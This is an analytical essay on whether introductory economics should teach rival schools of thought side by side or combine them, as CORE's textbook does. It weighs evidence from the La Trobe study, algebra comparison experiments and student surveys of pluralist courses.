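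Each school loses something when its ideas enter the framework. CORE Econ's *Looking forward to economics after The Economy 2.0* says that CORE has not "swallowed whole" the thinkers who influenced it. CORE uses Hayek's account of information but rejects his conclusion that governments should do little beyond enforcing property rights and the basic rules of markets. It uses Marx's point about effort without his theory of value. Wolff objected to this kind of borrowing in Bowles's earlier work with Gintis. The wage formula is also very close to one that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, both mainstream economists, published in 1984.

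The model explains only part of the Firestone case. A pay cut reduces what workers lose by being fired, so the model predicts less effort. But the Decatur workers apparently made bad tyres because they were angry, and the formula doesn't include anger. A Marxian lecturer would probably have spent longer on the strike. CORE does include fairness in its wider framework, which it compares with the usual introductory course.

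| Topic | Usual introductory course | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| People | Far-sighted and self-interested | Sometimes short-sighted, and also care about fairness and social norms |
| Information | Complete | Usually incomplete, and some people know more than others |
| Contracts | Cover everything, and enforcement costs nothing | Cannot guarantee things like effort at work |
| Power | Monopolies and governments have it | Employers and lenders have it too |
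| The economy as a whole | Stabilises itself | Can be stable or unstable |

Students reach this comparison only after finishing the book, and most of the ideas in the right-hand column are already common among mainstream researchers. Students would not learn from the comparison how post-Keynesian or Austrian economists explain anything.

### The case for a shared set of tools

Bowles and Carlin (2020), in *What Students Learn in Economics 101*, present CORE as a successor to Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook. Samuelson wrote after the Great Depression and made Keynes's ideas a standard part of introductory courses. Today's leading textbooks date from the two calm decades before 2007, and Bowles and Carlin think the financial crisis, inequality and climate change have made them outdated.

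They tested part of this claim with topic modelling, in which a computer finds words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each book deals with each group of words. VoxEU's *Another Samuelson 1948 moment* reports that an earlier textbook by Richard Ely and others gave more space to subjects such as transport, agriculture and the gold standard, while Samuelson's stood out for its attention to total spending in the economy.

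Bowles and Carlin argue that economists already have the tools for the new problems and teach them to doctoral students. In *A new paradigm for the introductory course in economics* (2017), they name Keynes, Hayek and John Nash, a mathematician who helped found game theory, as the thinkers who began to transform the subject in the mid-twentieth century. Only Keynes's contribution reached the introductory course. In *Time for a change*, a reply to their paper, Komlos (2020) agrees that they make an excellent case for updating the course.

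The students who campaigned for pluralism could accept nearly all of this, but they disagree with Bowles and Carlin about how to teach rival schools. Bowles and Carlin call contrasting the schools pluralism by juxtaposition. They acknowledge that at its best it teaches students to criticise ideas from different points of view, but fear that it can turn economics into a "paradigm tournament" with few shared concepts. They prefer pluralism by integration, which puts the insights of several schools into one coherent framework, and they point out that Samuelson did not write a textbook called *Keynesian versus Classical Economics*. Integration, they argue, lets students "do economics rather than simply to talk about it".

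In Unit 6, for example, students work out Maria's wage using a method for analysing choices from Unit 3 and game theory from Unit 4. They can then use the result to think about a minimum wage, unemployment or software that monitors people working at home. A lecturer who moves to a new school of thought every fortnight has to keep introducing new tools, and her students may never become good at using any of them. Moosavian's 50-row table of classicals and Keynesians is a fair example of what Bowles and Carlin want to avoid.

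But side-by-side teaching does not have to be like that. Students who worked through the minimum wage class with their own numbers would be doing economics in every sense that Bowles and Carlin intend. One policy could easily take several classes, though, and a lecturer with a full syllabus might reasonably prefer to cover more problems with one set of tools.

Samuelson's example also shows a drawback of combining schools. If two schools contradict each other, whoever combines them has to give something up, and a beginner will not know what it was. Samuelson called his combination of Keynes with older theory a "grand neoclassical synthesis", and from the 1950s economists in Cambridge, England, attacked the theory of capital and profit it relied on. Many heterodox economists concluded that their ideas could not be combined with neoclassical ones. Post-Keynesians also complain that the synthesis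 lost Keynes's emphasis on uncertainty.

### Is one synthesis still one theory?

The student network Rethinking Economics said in a 2014 statement that CORE was "not an answer to our demands for reform". The students liked its more engaging style but wanted debate between schools, with a central place for the history of economic thought. When Bowles presented CORE as a kind of pluralism in 2018, they replied in openDemocracy's *Will the real rethinkers please stand up?* that CORE's students met "a singular version of economic truth". They complained that the textbook did not always acknowledge where its ideas came from and rarely mentioned other interpretations. As the alternative, they offered their own reader, which covers nine schools in nine chapters.

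The complaint about origins fits the current edition less well. Unit 6 has a short profile of Simon that contrasts his view of organisations with Hayek's faith in prices. The complaint about other interpretations is more accurate. After the profile, students answer a multiple-choice question about what Simon argued, but they are not asked whether he or Hayek was right. Other exercises are more open. One is about when monitoring employees is likely to backfire, though students can answer it using only CORE's framework.

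Tim Thornton, who directs the School of Political Economy in Melbourne, makes the students' objection more precise in *The Case for Genuine Pluralism in Economics Education* (2026). He argues that a theory assembled from many sources is still one theory, and compares it to fusion cooking, which may use ingredients from several cuisines but "still offers only a single dish". He finds CORE's framework interesting and recommends the fuller versions in Bowles's earlier work, but he objects to students learning it as the only framework.

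Thornton also thinks Bowles and Carlin have misused the word "integration". He associates its use in the philosophy of science with Sandra Mitchell, who wants scientists to combine theories without merging them. Her example in *Why integrative pluralism?* is how social insects divide their work. Different models explain different parts of it, and a biologist studying a particular colony has to put the partial explanations together. Mitchell doubts that anyone could merge the models themselves into a single robust theory, because each leaves out different things for different purposes.

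An economics lecturer could teach this way too. Students would keep several theories separate but combine them to explain a particular event, such as British inflation in 2022, by deciding how much to attribute to energy prices, wages, profits and total spending. This would work only where the explanations are compatible, as different explanations of why insects divide up their work may be. Students could not combine a theory that an economy tends towards full employment with one that denies it.

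Thornton is right that CORE is not pluralist in the sense the students intended, and Bowles and Carlin's term is easily misunderstood. But a department still has to decide whether the course is good. The French students of PEPS-Économie reviewed the textbook and, according to ISIPE's 2015 statement, sensibly concluded that it was not a pluralist curriculum but could serve as the mainstream part of one. A department that adopted their suggestion would replace the older textbook with CORE and still have to make room for the other schools.

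### Carment and Thornton on inflation

Luciano Carment, who teaches political economy at the University of Sydney, wants a different kind of combined course. He finds many sections of *The Economy* "disappointingly similar" to other mainstream textbooks, but he shares the aim of producing graduates who can do economics. He would organise courses around problems such as inequality and climate change, and teach whatever concepts and methods help with them. When he explains that banks create money by lending, he does not mind whether his students remember that the idea is post-Keynesian.

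He would also teach some mainstream methods. Input-output analysis, for example, tracks what each industry buys from every other, so students can estimate how a rise in energy prices spreads. Carment says heterodox programmes generally leave such methods out because they did not originate in a heterodox school.

Carment worries most that students who always see the schools in conflict will become "ontology warriors", who think their job is to defend one school against the others. He observes that even researchers are losing interest in these disputes. Younger post-Keynesians rarely use the label and often publish alongside other political economists as specialists in "critical macro-finance". His point about researchers is reasonable, but he has no evidence that comparing schools makes students partisan, and Mearman's students tended to end up somewhere in the middle.

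Carment also claims that students now care more about solving urgent problems than about hearing rival theories. Thornton replies that Carment gives no evidence for this, and that the most popular subject at his school, by five to one, covers nine schools of thought. But people who enrol at a school of political economy are hardly typical. CORE's survey doesn't settle the question either, because it asked students which problems mattered to them, not how they wanted to study them.

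The two disagree most concretely over inflation. Carment suggests reducing Bill Phillips, namesake of the Phillips curve, to a footnote and going straight to Isabella Weber. Students would begin with a recent event, follow price increases from energy and other essential goods through the rest of the economy, and discuss what governments could have done. They would also study a living female economist early in the course. Carment complains that the usual historical sequence takes five or six weeks to reach anyone but white men born before the twentieth century.

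Thornton objects that Weber may be wrong, citing Marc Lavoie, a leading post-Keynesian who has criticised the idea that profits drove the inflation after the pandemic. One reason for caution is that the profit share can rise even when firms keep their mark-ups the same. Suppose a firm spends £6 on labour and £4 on materials for each unit, and adds a mark-up of 50 per cent. It charges £15 and makes £5 profit. After paying for materials, it has £11 left for wages and profits, and profits make up 45 per cent of that. If materials rise to £8 and the mark-up stays the same, the price rises to £21 and the profit to £7. Profits now make up 54 per cent of the £13 left after materials.

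Profits have increased in pounds and as a share of income, although the firm has not raised its mark-up. A student who has heard only that profits drove inflation might take these figures as proof that firms became greedier. She might then support a policy against excessive mark-ups when the real problem was the cost of materials. Weber's supporters could reply that firms with less market power would have had to absorb some of that cost, so the fixed mark-up itself needs explaining. Students need to hear both arguments, and Carment's plan gives the lecturer no particular reason to include the second.

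Carment answers this sort of criticism by saying that students can learn to question ideas without always hearing an explicit alternative. They can do so when the weakness is obvious, such as an unrealistic assumption about biscuits. They are less likely to manage it with inflation, where the weakness becomes visible only when someone works through a different explanation.

Thornton's reply does not quite support teaching by schools, though. Weber and Lavoie both see inflation largely as a conflict over income, and Thornton himself says that explanations vary considerably within that view. A class that compared one post-Keynesian, one New Keynesian and one Austrian account would probably miss the disagreement he cares about, because students would learn more about whether conflict over income is the right starting point than about which version of that theory fits the facts. There is useful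 disagreement within schools as well as between them, so a course built on problems could include plenty of it.

The choice therefore depends partly on time. Thornton denies that time is short, since a typical degree has 24 units and an economics major has at least eight of them. He also calculates that a twelve-week course on the history of economic thought can give Smith, Ricardo, Marx, Marshall, Veblen and Keynes a week each and still have six weeks for more recent or neglected thinkers. At that pace students would recognise a dozen names without learning to use anyone's theory. A lecturer with three weeks on inflation could let students work properly with Weber's account and Lavoie's criticism, or introduce three schools more briefly, but could hardly do both well.

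Carment sees a use for side-by-side teaching, particularly in the first year, and does not propose abandoning it. He also admits that schools give a course a clear structure, with natural starting and stopping points, and that he has not yet worked out how to replace that structure. Bowles and Carlin's framework provides one, but without the variety Carment wants.

### What happened to students' marks

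The main evidence on CORE's results comes from La Trobe University in Australia. *Testing a new approach to teaching introductory economics* (Cardak, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) compared students who took an introductory subject based on *The Economy* with students at the same university, in the same semester, who used the Australian version of Mankiw's textbook. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the two groups' results changed, so a lasting gap in ability between them should not distort the findings.

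The CORE students' average mark in later subjects was 0.26 standard deviations higher. If marks follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. This is a substantial benefit from a single subject, and perhaps surprising, because the later marks covered all subjects, not only economics.

But David Walker and Sue O'Keefe had introduced CORE as part of a student-centred approach with more real-world data, according to *A new approach to teaching economics*, a La Trobe article about the research. Students might have done as well with Mankiw's book if they had been taught the same way. Walker and O'Keefe are also two of the study's four authors, so they were evaluating their own reform. A difference-in-differences design cannot rule out that some other change affected only one group, such as a change in how students chose between the two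 subjects.

IEA overstates the finding when it reports that students taught with CORE "perform better in all subjects". The researchers compared CORE with one other textbook at one university, and found that CORE students had a higher average across later subjects. Carment also quotes Jo Michell, who reviewed CORE in 2023 and feared that students with little access to tutors would struggle with the textbook. The result gives limited reassurance about this, because although the La Trobe students evidently coped, their lecturers had redesigned the teaching around them.

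The study also doesn't help a department choose between Bowles and Carlin's approach and Thornton's, because the comparison group used a conventional textbook rather than taking a course on rival schools. A more useful trial would randomly assign students to a CORE course or a side-by-side course, with equally enthusiastic lecturers, and give both groups the same unfamiliar policy problem at the end. Bowles and Carlin would expect the CORE students to produce the better analysis, while Thornton would expect the side-by-side students to notice more of what that analysis left out.

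## Whether to compare schools before or after learning the standard tools

A department that wants students to learn the standard tools and compare schools has to decide which comes first. Most degrees begin with the tools and cover rival schools only in a final-year option, if at all. Many pluralists would rather begin with the disagreements between schools.

### What beginners can judge

The argument for teaching tools first is that students can't judge a dispute without understanding its terms. Students who don't see why an extra worker can cost the only employer in a market more than that worker's wage will probably rely on their politics to judge the claim that employers have power over wages. The post-Keynesian reply, that a higher minimum wage can shift the labour demand curve, means little to students who have only just learned what a labour demand curve is.

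Pluralists have their own reason to teach the standard tools. Thornton wants neoclassical economics in every pluralist curriculum, partly because many of the other schools react directly against it. Students who don't know the theory can't tell what its critics object to.

But learning the terms first usually means learning one side's terms. Carment quotes Yanis Varoufakis, who points out that a Keynesian and a neoclassical economist disagree even about what probability means in social life. Lancaster (2023) finds the same problem in how textbooks define economics, in *Keeping minds open*, a master's thesis from the University of Hasselt in Belgium. He writes that by the late twentieth century most textbooks defined the subject by its method, an idea that the British economist Lionel Robbins had promoted in the 1930s. Robbins insisted that all economists accept the same core assumptions about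 how people make decisions. A student who learns such a definition in the first week adopts one side's view before studying the debate.

This is a good reason to tell students where their terms come from, but a weaker reason to postpone the tools. Everyone has to start with some school's terms, and a beginner learning three vocabularies at once may not learn any of them.

The more common argument for starting with comparison is that students who learn only one approach take it for the whole subject. Carment thinks many already do this when they arrive, because school lessons and the financial news present economics as a settled science. He considers correcting this the first task of a heterodox programme, so he says contrasting schools of thought has "special value" for first-year students, even though he generally prefers combined teaching. He would start with the contrasts and move towards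 combined teaching in later classes. The main question for him is how quickly to make that change.

Carment and Thornton therefore agree on what should come first. However, they both teach political economy, mostly to students who chose it. Several hundred business students in a compulsory course may be less curious about why economists disagree.

Lancaster proposes a compromise for a course of that kind. Students would still learn the neoclassical tools, but the lecturer would tell them early on that there are debates and roughly where the disagreements lie, without expecting them to follow the debates in detail yet. He wrote short online modules on the definition of economics, supply and demand, costs, Adam Smith's invisible hand and the factors of production. Only one recent student, his son, saw them. Lancaster could not test them on a class because the course runs in the first term and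 he did most of the work in the second.

A map like this takes little class time and would at least stop students from thinking that all economists agree. But if nothing later in the course depends on it, most will probably forget it by the exam.

### Thornton's rule

Thornton's rule of thumb is that the fewer economics units students take, the more pluralist those units should be. A student who takes only one should therefore get a survey of rival schools. He thinks that student needs to know that economics is "a contest of ideas", that values shape economists' analysis, and that a school's starting points strongly influence its conclusions. He considers these points more important than opportunity cost or the gains from trade. He cites the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson, who wrote in 1955 that the purpose of studying economics was to learn "how to avoid being deceived by economists".

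In the typical degree Thornton describes, a student who majors in economics takes at least eight 12-week units, which add up to at least 96 weeks of classes. If her department teaches the tools first, she can still study the rival schools later. A student who takes only one unit has 12 weeks and no later course, so she will miss anything her lecturer postpones.

The same student also has the fewest tools. If beginners really cannot judge a dispute until they understand its terms, she may finish the survey knowing that economists disagree but unable to follow any of their disagreements. A 12-week survey of nine schools would leave little more than a week for each. By contrast, a lecturer can teach opportunity cost in an hour, and it is useful to anyone deciding how to spend an evening or a budget.

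Departments also often cannot apply the rule as Thornton states it, because students who will take one unit sit in the same introductory class as students who will take eight, and many have not yet decided how many they will take. If one course has to serve everybody, the rule supports including some comparison in it. But the rule does not show that beginners can learn from the comparison, which experiments would need to test.

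### Comparing methods in algebra

Economists have hardly tested the order of teaching in controlled experiments. Psychologists have done more, mostly in school mathematics. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, review a series of experiments in which they taught pupils two ways to solve the same equation. One page of their materials showed these two solutions side by side:

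| Standard method | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 | 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 |
| 5y + 5 = 3y + 3 + 8 | 2(y + 1) = 8 |
| 5y + 5 = 3y + 11 | y + 1 = 4 |
| 2y + 5 = 11 | y = 3 |
| 2y = 6 | |
| y = 3 | |

The shortcut treats (y + 1) as a single object, which saves two steps. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star published the first experiment in 2007. In it, 70 seventh-grade pupils worked in pairs for three lessons. The researchers randomly assigned some pairs to compare the two solutions and answer questions such as why one might choose the shortcut. The other pairs studied worked examples one at a time and answered questions about each. All the pupils then received the same direct instruction.

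The pupils who compared methods became better at solving equations. They also gained more procedural flexibility, the researchers' term for knowing several methods and choosing one that suits the problem. The two groups did equally well on questions about concepts, such as which terms one can combine.

Most of these pupils already knew one of the methods. In 2009 the researchers repeated the study with 236 pupils who had little experience of equations, and the result depended on what each pupil knew. Pupils who had tried to use algebra on a test beforehand learned more from comparing. Those who had not tried algebra did better, in both concepts and methods, by studying the examples one at a time. The beginners who had to compare seemed overwhelmed and got through less of the material. General mathematical ability made no difference to whether comparison helped.

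This is the best experimental support for teaching tools first, but the next experiment complicates it. In 2012 the team gave 198 pupils fewer types of problem, fewer examples and an extra half hour. Pupils who compared methods from the start became more flexible than those who studied them one at a time, whether or not they already knew some algebra, and they were still more flexible a month later. On the other measures the two groups were about equal.

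A third group spent the first day on one method and compared it with others on the second. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to a standard economics degree. These pupils learned the least, although the researchers had expected the approach to suit beginners. One possible reason is that they started on the alternatives a day later and had less time to practise them. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues still think some delay might help, for example if pupils first studied several methods separately and then compared them.

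The type of comparison matters as well as its timing. Rittle-Johnson and Star (2009), in *Compared to what?*, had 162 pupils compare either two methods for the same problem, one method on two different types of problem, or one method on two nearly identical problems. Comparing methods improved pupils' flexibility and grasp of concepts the most, followed by comparing types of problem. The US Department of Education's Institute of Education Sciences judged that at least one finding from the study offered "promising evidence" that the teaching worked. Most optional courses in an economics degree resemble comparing types of problem, because students apply the same core theory to a new topic. Students would be comparing methods if they explained one rise in inflation in two ways.

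Comparison also helps students learn things that are easy to confuse. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2020), in *How can cognitive science research help improve education?*, describe two experiments by Esther Ziegler and Elsbeth Stern with pupils who knew little algebra. Some studied xy + xy + xy = 3xy next to xy · xy · xy = x³y³, while others finished all the addition examples before starting on multiplication. The pupils who saw the two together learned more. Studying Austrians and monetarists together might similarly help economics students tell them apart, since both schools blame inflation on money but disagree about how new money affects prices.

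The results were weaker when ordinary teachers replaced the researchers. In a year-long randomised trial, algebra teachers received extra materials for comparing methods but used them far less than expected, and their pupils learned no more than other pupils. After the team revised the materials and gave teachers more help, preliminary results were better, but they came from tests the researchers had designed. An economics lecturer preparing rival accounts of every topic would find it at least as easy to go back to the textbook.

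The 2026 review *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* still reports gains from comparing algebra strategies only with a condition about the pupils.

### Cases before the lecture

Students can also compare things before they hear any theory. Schwartz and Bransford (1998) argue in *A Time for Telling* that lectures work well once students have noticed the differences that the lecture will explain. In one exercise, students learning about memory read six people's lists of what happens on a visit to the doctor and had to find and graph the patterns. For instance, five of the six mentioned reading a magazine, but only one mentioned following the nurse.

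The largest of their three experiments had 36 college students in three groups. One group analysed the lists and similar data for 80 minutes and heard a lecture on memory two days later. A second group summarised a textbook chapter for 80 minutes and then heard the same lecture. The third group analysed the data twice and had no lecture. A week later, all the students had to predict the results of a new experiment on how well people remember a passage about washing clothes.

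The students who analysed the data and heard the lecture made 43.8 per cent of the predictions that the theory would support, compared with 14.6 per cent for those who summarised the chapter and 16.7 per cent for those who only analysed data. These differences are large, but each group had only 12 students. With four possible predictions per student, the percentages correspond to 21, 7 and 8 predictions out of 48.

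An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 24 students, shows how an ordinary exam can miss such differences. Each student analysed the data for some ideas, read a summary of the data for others, and then heard a lecture on all of them. The students averaged 93 per cent on true-or-false questions and did well with both sets of ideas, but they made far more predictions from the ideas whose data they had analysed. An economics exam in which students match economists to schools is much like the true-or-false test, and would reveal little about which order of teaching worked better.

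Schwartz and Bransford did not try giving the lecture before the data, and they leave open whether that would have worked as well. Schwartz reports on a 2011 physics study that did vary the order. All 128 adolescents worked on the same contrasting cases, but some learned the concepts and formulas beforehand, while others had to invent a formula and heard the explanation afterwards. The two groups became equally good at using the formulas, but Schwartz concludes that explaining first can keep students from learning the underlying structure, which they need when a problem looks unfamiliar. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012) suggest that exploring problems first helps children notice inconsistencies in what they thought they knew.

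In a 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn also found that comparison improved learning in mathematics, science and language. According to Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, the meta-analysis showed that explaining the main points after students compare examples can work better than explaining them before.

Before teaching any school, an economics lecturer could give students a few years of figures on prices, wages, profits, energy costs and interest rates in three countries, and ask them what rose first and where inflation fell fastest. She could teach the New Keynesian and post-Keynesian explanations of inflation the following week. By then the students would know some of the facts each theory has to explain, and they might notice which ones it leaves out.

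### Disputes without an answer key

Both solutions to the algebra problem give y = 3, which a pupil can check by putting 3 back into the equation, so she only has to decide which method is more convenient. An economics student who compares two accounts of inflation gets two different recommendations about interest rates and has no equation to check them against.

One of the mathematics experiments is a little closer to economics, because pupils compared estimates and neither was simply correct. Star and Rittle-Johnson taught 157 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils to estimate products such as 37 × 29. Rounding both numbers gives 40 × 30 = 1,200, which is easy to work out. Rounding only the second gives 37 × 30 = 1,110, which takes more effort but is closer to the exact product, 1,073. As in the earlier experiments, pupils who compared methods became more flexible, and those who already knew more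 than average about estimating also retained the concepts better. But the class could still measure how far off each estimate was, whereas post-Keynesians and Austrians don't agree on a figure to measure against.

Another experiment would be harder to copy in an economics course. Pupils learning about decimals gained more from comparing a correct method with an incorrect one than from comparing two correct ones. Their teacher knew which method was correct, but an economics lecturer who labelled one school incorrect would be settling the dispute for her students. She can still use the technique on particular errors, such as the belief that a rising profit share proves firms have raised their mark-ups.

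The finding that comparing methods can overwhelm beginners probably applies to economics better than the gains from comparison do. Two unfamiliar methods overload a pupil because she has to keep both in mind at once, whether or not the problem has a known answer. The risk should be greater in economics because a school of thought is far larger than a method for solving equations.

How serious this is depends on whether first-year students are beginners. If Carment is right, they arrive with a version of mainstream economics, much like the pupils who knew one method and benefited from comparing it with another. But those pupils had at least tried to use algebra, which is much more preparation than a general impression that markets work. A department could check by asking new students to work out on paper how a rent ceiling would affect the number of flats available. Those who can are probably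 ready for a second explanation straight away, while the others may need a week or two with the first.

These experiments don't directly test the fear that students will take the first approach they learn for the whole subject. The closest measure is flexibility, for which the researchers counted whether pupils accepted unusual but valid ways to solve an equation. Pupils who spent just one day on a single method did worse than the others, which is a little worrying. But we can't infer from one day of algebra how two years of microeconomics affect a student's willingness to consider Marxist economics.

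The experiments support early comparison more than a long delay, but only if the lecturer covers less material, more slowly. This fits Thornton's rule better than it fits a survey of nine schools. A 12-week introductory unit could spend four weeks on each of three questions, such as a minimum wage, a rise in inflation and a financial crisis. For each question, students would look at data in the first week, learn the standard model in the second and a rival account in the third, and compare the two in the fourth. They would miss most of the schools and several chapters of the textbook, but those who go on to major in economics would have at least 84 more weeks to learn them.

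## What studies of pluralist teaching found

Most students surveyed or interviewed about pluralist economics courses say they enjoyed them, and many think the courses made them more critical. Most of these studies were small, and none of these findings comes from a test of whether the students reason better about the economy than students who took a standard course.

In 1991 Charles Barone claimed that students at Dickinson College in Pennsylvania who studied heterodox as well as mainstream economics had stopped expecting a single right answer, showed better judgement and did better in policy debates. Mearman, Wakeley and colleagues (2009), in *Does pluralism in economics education make better educated, happier students?*, found little other evidence and called for systematic research. Garnett (2011), in *Contending perspectives, 20 years on*, a reassessment of Barone's approach, wrote that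 people increasingly wanted proof that students had learned what courses promised.

### Enjoyment and confusion

In 2007 and 2008, Mearman and colleagues held group discussions with 23 volunteers at five British universities and asked how well economics helps people understand real issues. The vast majority preferred to study a range of perspectives. One student found the conflicting views fascinating, but another had trouble keeping up when each new economist said something completely different.

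Only one of the five groups was taking an explicitly pluralist programme. The other four had learned mainly mainstream economics with some heterodox material, so their preference is better evidence of what students want to study than of how well a pluralist degree works. The volunteers were also unusual. Their average age was 27, only seven studied economics alone, and the researchers found them mostly through colleagues who were sympathetic to heterodox economics. Members of the same team had found less enthusiasm in an online survey. It asked students which missing topics they would have liked to cover, and few students mentioned debate, although some named particular schools of thought.

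A history of thought course at the University of Northampton offers better evidence about ordinary students, because the university had no tradition of pluralist teaching and the students had not gone there for it. In *Recharting the History of Economic Thought*, Deane, Van Waeyenberge and Maxwell describe how Kevin Deane began in 2013 by lecturing on the great economists in chronological order. He saw he was losing his second-year students and redesigned the course halfway through.

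In the new version, groups of three students spend most of the first ten weeks researching one economist and making a poster. After that, each lecture is about a question, such as whether people are rational optimisers. Deane explains the neoclassical answer, criticises it on its own terms and then brings in other economists. In the rationality lecture, students try puzzles adapted from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then discuss Keynes on uncertainty, Adam Smith on the wish to be liked, and Marx on how historical circumstances limit people's choices.

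About a third of the 71 students in the first two years answered a survey. Of the 23 whose answers Deane and colleagues report, 20 wanted more exposure to alternative theories, and 18 said the course helped them make sense of their other modules. Sixteen learned only when the course began, or later, that their first-year teaching had been mainly neoclassical. Some interviewees had studied economics for three years by then. This fairly directly supports the pluralists' fear that students mistake one approach for the whole subject, though a student could have known that economists disagree without knowing the word "neoclassical".

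If none of the 48 students missing from these results wanted more alternative theory, support across the two classes would be 28 per cent instead of 87. All 23 respondents also said the course had a positive effect on their understanding of economic realities, but the only other option was "negative", so students who had noticed no effect could not say so.

Colleagues of Deane's interviewed eight students in more depth. Several had been confused at first, and one had struggled for a couple of months. Another became less engaged with the standard modules, because a class on what was wrong with their assumptions made it hard to accept a microeconomics lecture that began with two people or two firms. Students also complained that they could not use the material in other modules, since knowing Marx, for example, earned them no marks in microeconomics. But they liked a joint lecture in which Deane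 and the microeconomics lecturer discussed the role of mathematics.

The complaints suggest that a single pluralist module could lower students' marks in the rest of their degree, or at least their interest in it. Comparing marks before and after the redesign would have helped to settle this, but Deane and colleagues studied attitudes and experiences, not learning outcomes. The redesign also replaced most of the first term's lectures with group work and fortnightly meetings, which some students enjoyed for their own sake. One interviewee was relieved to find that economics wasn't all "a load of numbers".

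In *Pluralism at Work*, Cooper and Ramey (2011) describe the economics degree in their own department at Hobart and William Smith Colleges, a small liberal arts institution in New York State. All economics majors there must take Political Economy, which covers institutionalist, post-Keynesian, Marxian and feminist economics, and lecturers bring rival views into many other courses. In 2008 the colleges took part in a national survey of 1,072 economics majors at 38 institutions. Of the colleges' 68 respondents, 92 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with the degree, compared with 81 per cent nationally. They were also more likely to consider economics a hard subject (66 per cent, compared with 36 per cent nationally), so an easier degree can't explain their greater satisfaction.

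Students who have never taken a pluralist course may also want one. Schweitzer-Krah and Engartner (2019), in *Students' perception of the pluralism debate in economics*, surveyed advanced students at five major German universities. The students shared most of the criticisms of the field but were reluctant to join the debate because they felt under pressure to perform. The campaigners' complaints are therefore probably more common than the size of their groups suggests. However, students who share these complaints may still dislike the proposed replacement for their degree.

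### Confidence and the teacher's opinions

John Harvey investigated two worries about courses on rival schools: that students leave confused, and that they leave with their professor's opinions. For *Student attitudes toward economic pluralism* (2011), he surveyed several sections of Contending Perspectives in Economics, a course at Texas Christian University. Students finished the course enthusiastic and more confident, although the instructor's school of thought had influenced them somewhat.

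The instructor's influence makes the gain in confidence harder to interpret. A student may feel more confident because she can now weigh one theory against another, or because her teacher has persuaded her that one of them is right. A lecturer could find out which by asking her to defend a school he rejects and having a supporter of that school mark the answer.

A 2018 study by Ciccotosto, which used course outlines and student surveys, also found that students in pluralist programmes in Italy were more satisfied, more confident in their abilities as economists and more aware of various economic topics, according to a brief summary by Rethinking Economics NL. The greater awareness is unsurprising if the pluralist programmes covered more topics. The greater confidence is more interesting, but students can overestimate their abilities, and employers or examiners would be better judges of them.

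Cioni and Rossi (2020), in *Whither pluralism in economics education?*, measured students' opinions more carefully, by asking for them on the first day of a course and again at the end of the semester. In 2016, 147 students at the University of Siena said how far they agreed with three statements. The course used CORE's *The Economy*, so the results concern the combined framework rather than side-by-side teaching. The textbook's contents should lead students to disagree with all three statements.

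One statement was that inequality and pollution are necessary consequences of economic progress. About 37 per cent of students gave the same answer both times, 27 per cent moved towards the textbook's position and 36 per cent moved away from it. On the statement that history, politics and institutions cannot influence economic systems, 14 per cent moved towards the textbook's position and 30 per cent moved away. On whether people aim only for their own material welfare, about 26 per cent moved towards it and 25 per cent moved away.

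Cioni and Rossi describe movement away from the textbook as "indoctrination", because it brought students closer to neoclassical or free-market views. The word is too strong for these figures, since some students will tick "disagree" in March and "strongly disagree" in June, or the reverse, without having changed their minds. A student who strongly disagreed at the start could only give the same answer again or move away from the textbook. Many students may have started there on institutions, since few people believe that politics cannot influence an economy. A comparison group who took no economics, or used another textbook, would have shown how much answers change without this textbook. Cioni and Rossi recognise this problem, and acknowledge that some of the students may have thought critically about the book and rejected its conclusions.

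Cioni and Rossi still see some support for teaching contrasting theories. On the statement about self-interest, students who had taken economics at school were about 18 percentage points less likely to move away from the textbook's position. They think these students benefited from encountering two different views. But most of the students had probably used a conventional textbook at school, without any explicit comparison, and may instead have had firmer opinions when they reached university.

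The Siena survey is more useful as a warning about satisfaction scores. Almost 64 per cent of the 227 students who answered the final questionnaire were fully satisfied with the textbook, and another quarter were more satisfied than not. Yet on two of the three statements, more students moved away from the textbook's position than towards it. Students can evidently enjoy a course without absorbing its main message, so high satisfaction with a pluralist course is weak evidence that anyone learned to compare theories.

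### Critical thinking, by students' own account

The British volunteers told Mearman and colleagues that studying economics had made them more questioning and better at arguing. They thought growing older alone did not explain the change. But they were talking about economics as a whole, and most had learned mainly mainstream economics. A defender of the standard degree could therefore cite the same remarks as evidence that it already teaches critical thinking.

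Mearman and colleagues also interpreted some comments generously. One student found it hard to say that economics can explain anything when two eminent economists may explain the same thing in completely different ways. The researchers heard frustration in this comment, but suggested that it could also mean the student was reconciled to uncertainty. Another student said that contradictions between Keynesians and post-Keynesians helped students make up their minds "easily". The researchers took this as a sign of engagement. Perhaps it was, but a student who can easily decide between two schools may not have understood either.

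The most believable finding comes from interviews with undergraduates in Toronto, because it partly contradicts what pluralists claim. Marcovitch (2016), in *Does pluralism matter?*, found that students whose degrees left out alternative theories still developed critical thinking, but that those who had studied several theoretical perspectives were better at explaining how theories differ and what their limits are. This partly supports both Garnett and those who want the rival theories taught. But students who have practised discussing the differences between theories are likely to be good at it. The harder question is whether they can use the skill on a policy they have never discussed in class.

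In the 2008 American survey, 65 per cent of the students at Hobart and William Smith rated their degree highly successful at teaching critical thinking, compared with 57 per cent nationally. With 68 respondents, the difference is five or six students. Of those respondents, 42 per cent were in their second year, and students usually take Political Economy, the main pluralist course, in their third or fourth. Many were therefore rating the degree before they had taken that course, although they had probably met rival theories elsewhere.

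The difference in communication skills was much larger, at 46 per cent against 25. Studying rival schools of thought might have contributed by giving students something to argue about. But the department had 14 teachers for 184 majors, so its students may have written and spoken more than students in large university lectures. A fairer comparison would be with small colleges that teach only mainstream economics.

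Cooper and Ramey also wrote to people who had graduated between 1999 and 2010, reasonably assuming that they would know better than current students which skills had proved useful. About 700 requests reached them, and 238 people replied. They rated how well the degree had prepared them in eight areas and how important each area had been since. The share rating their preparation 4 or 5 out of 5 was highest for problem solving (79%) and critical thinking (78%), and lowest for specific knowledge of the economy (63%) and quantitative skills (62%).

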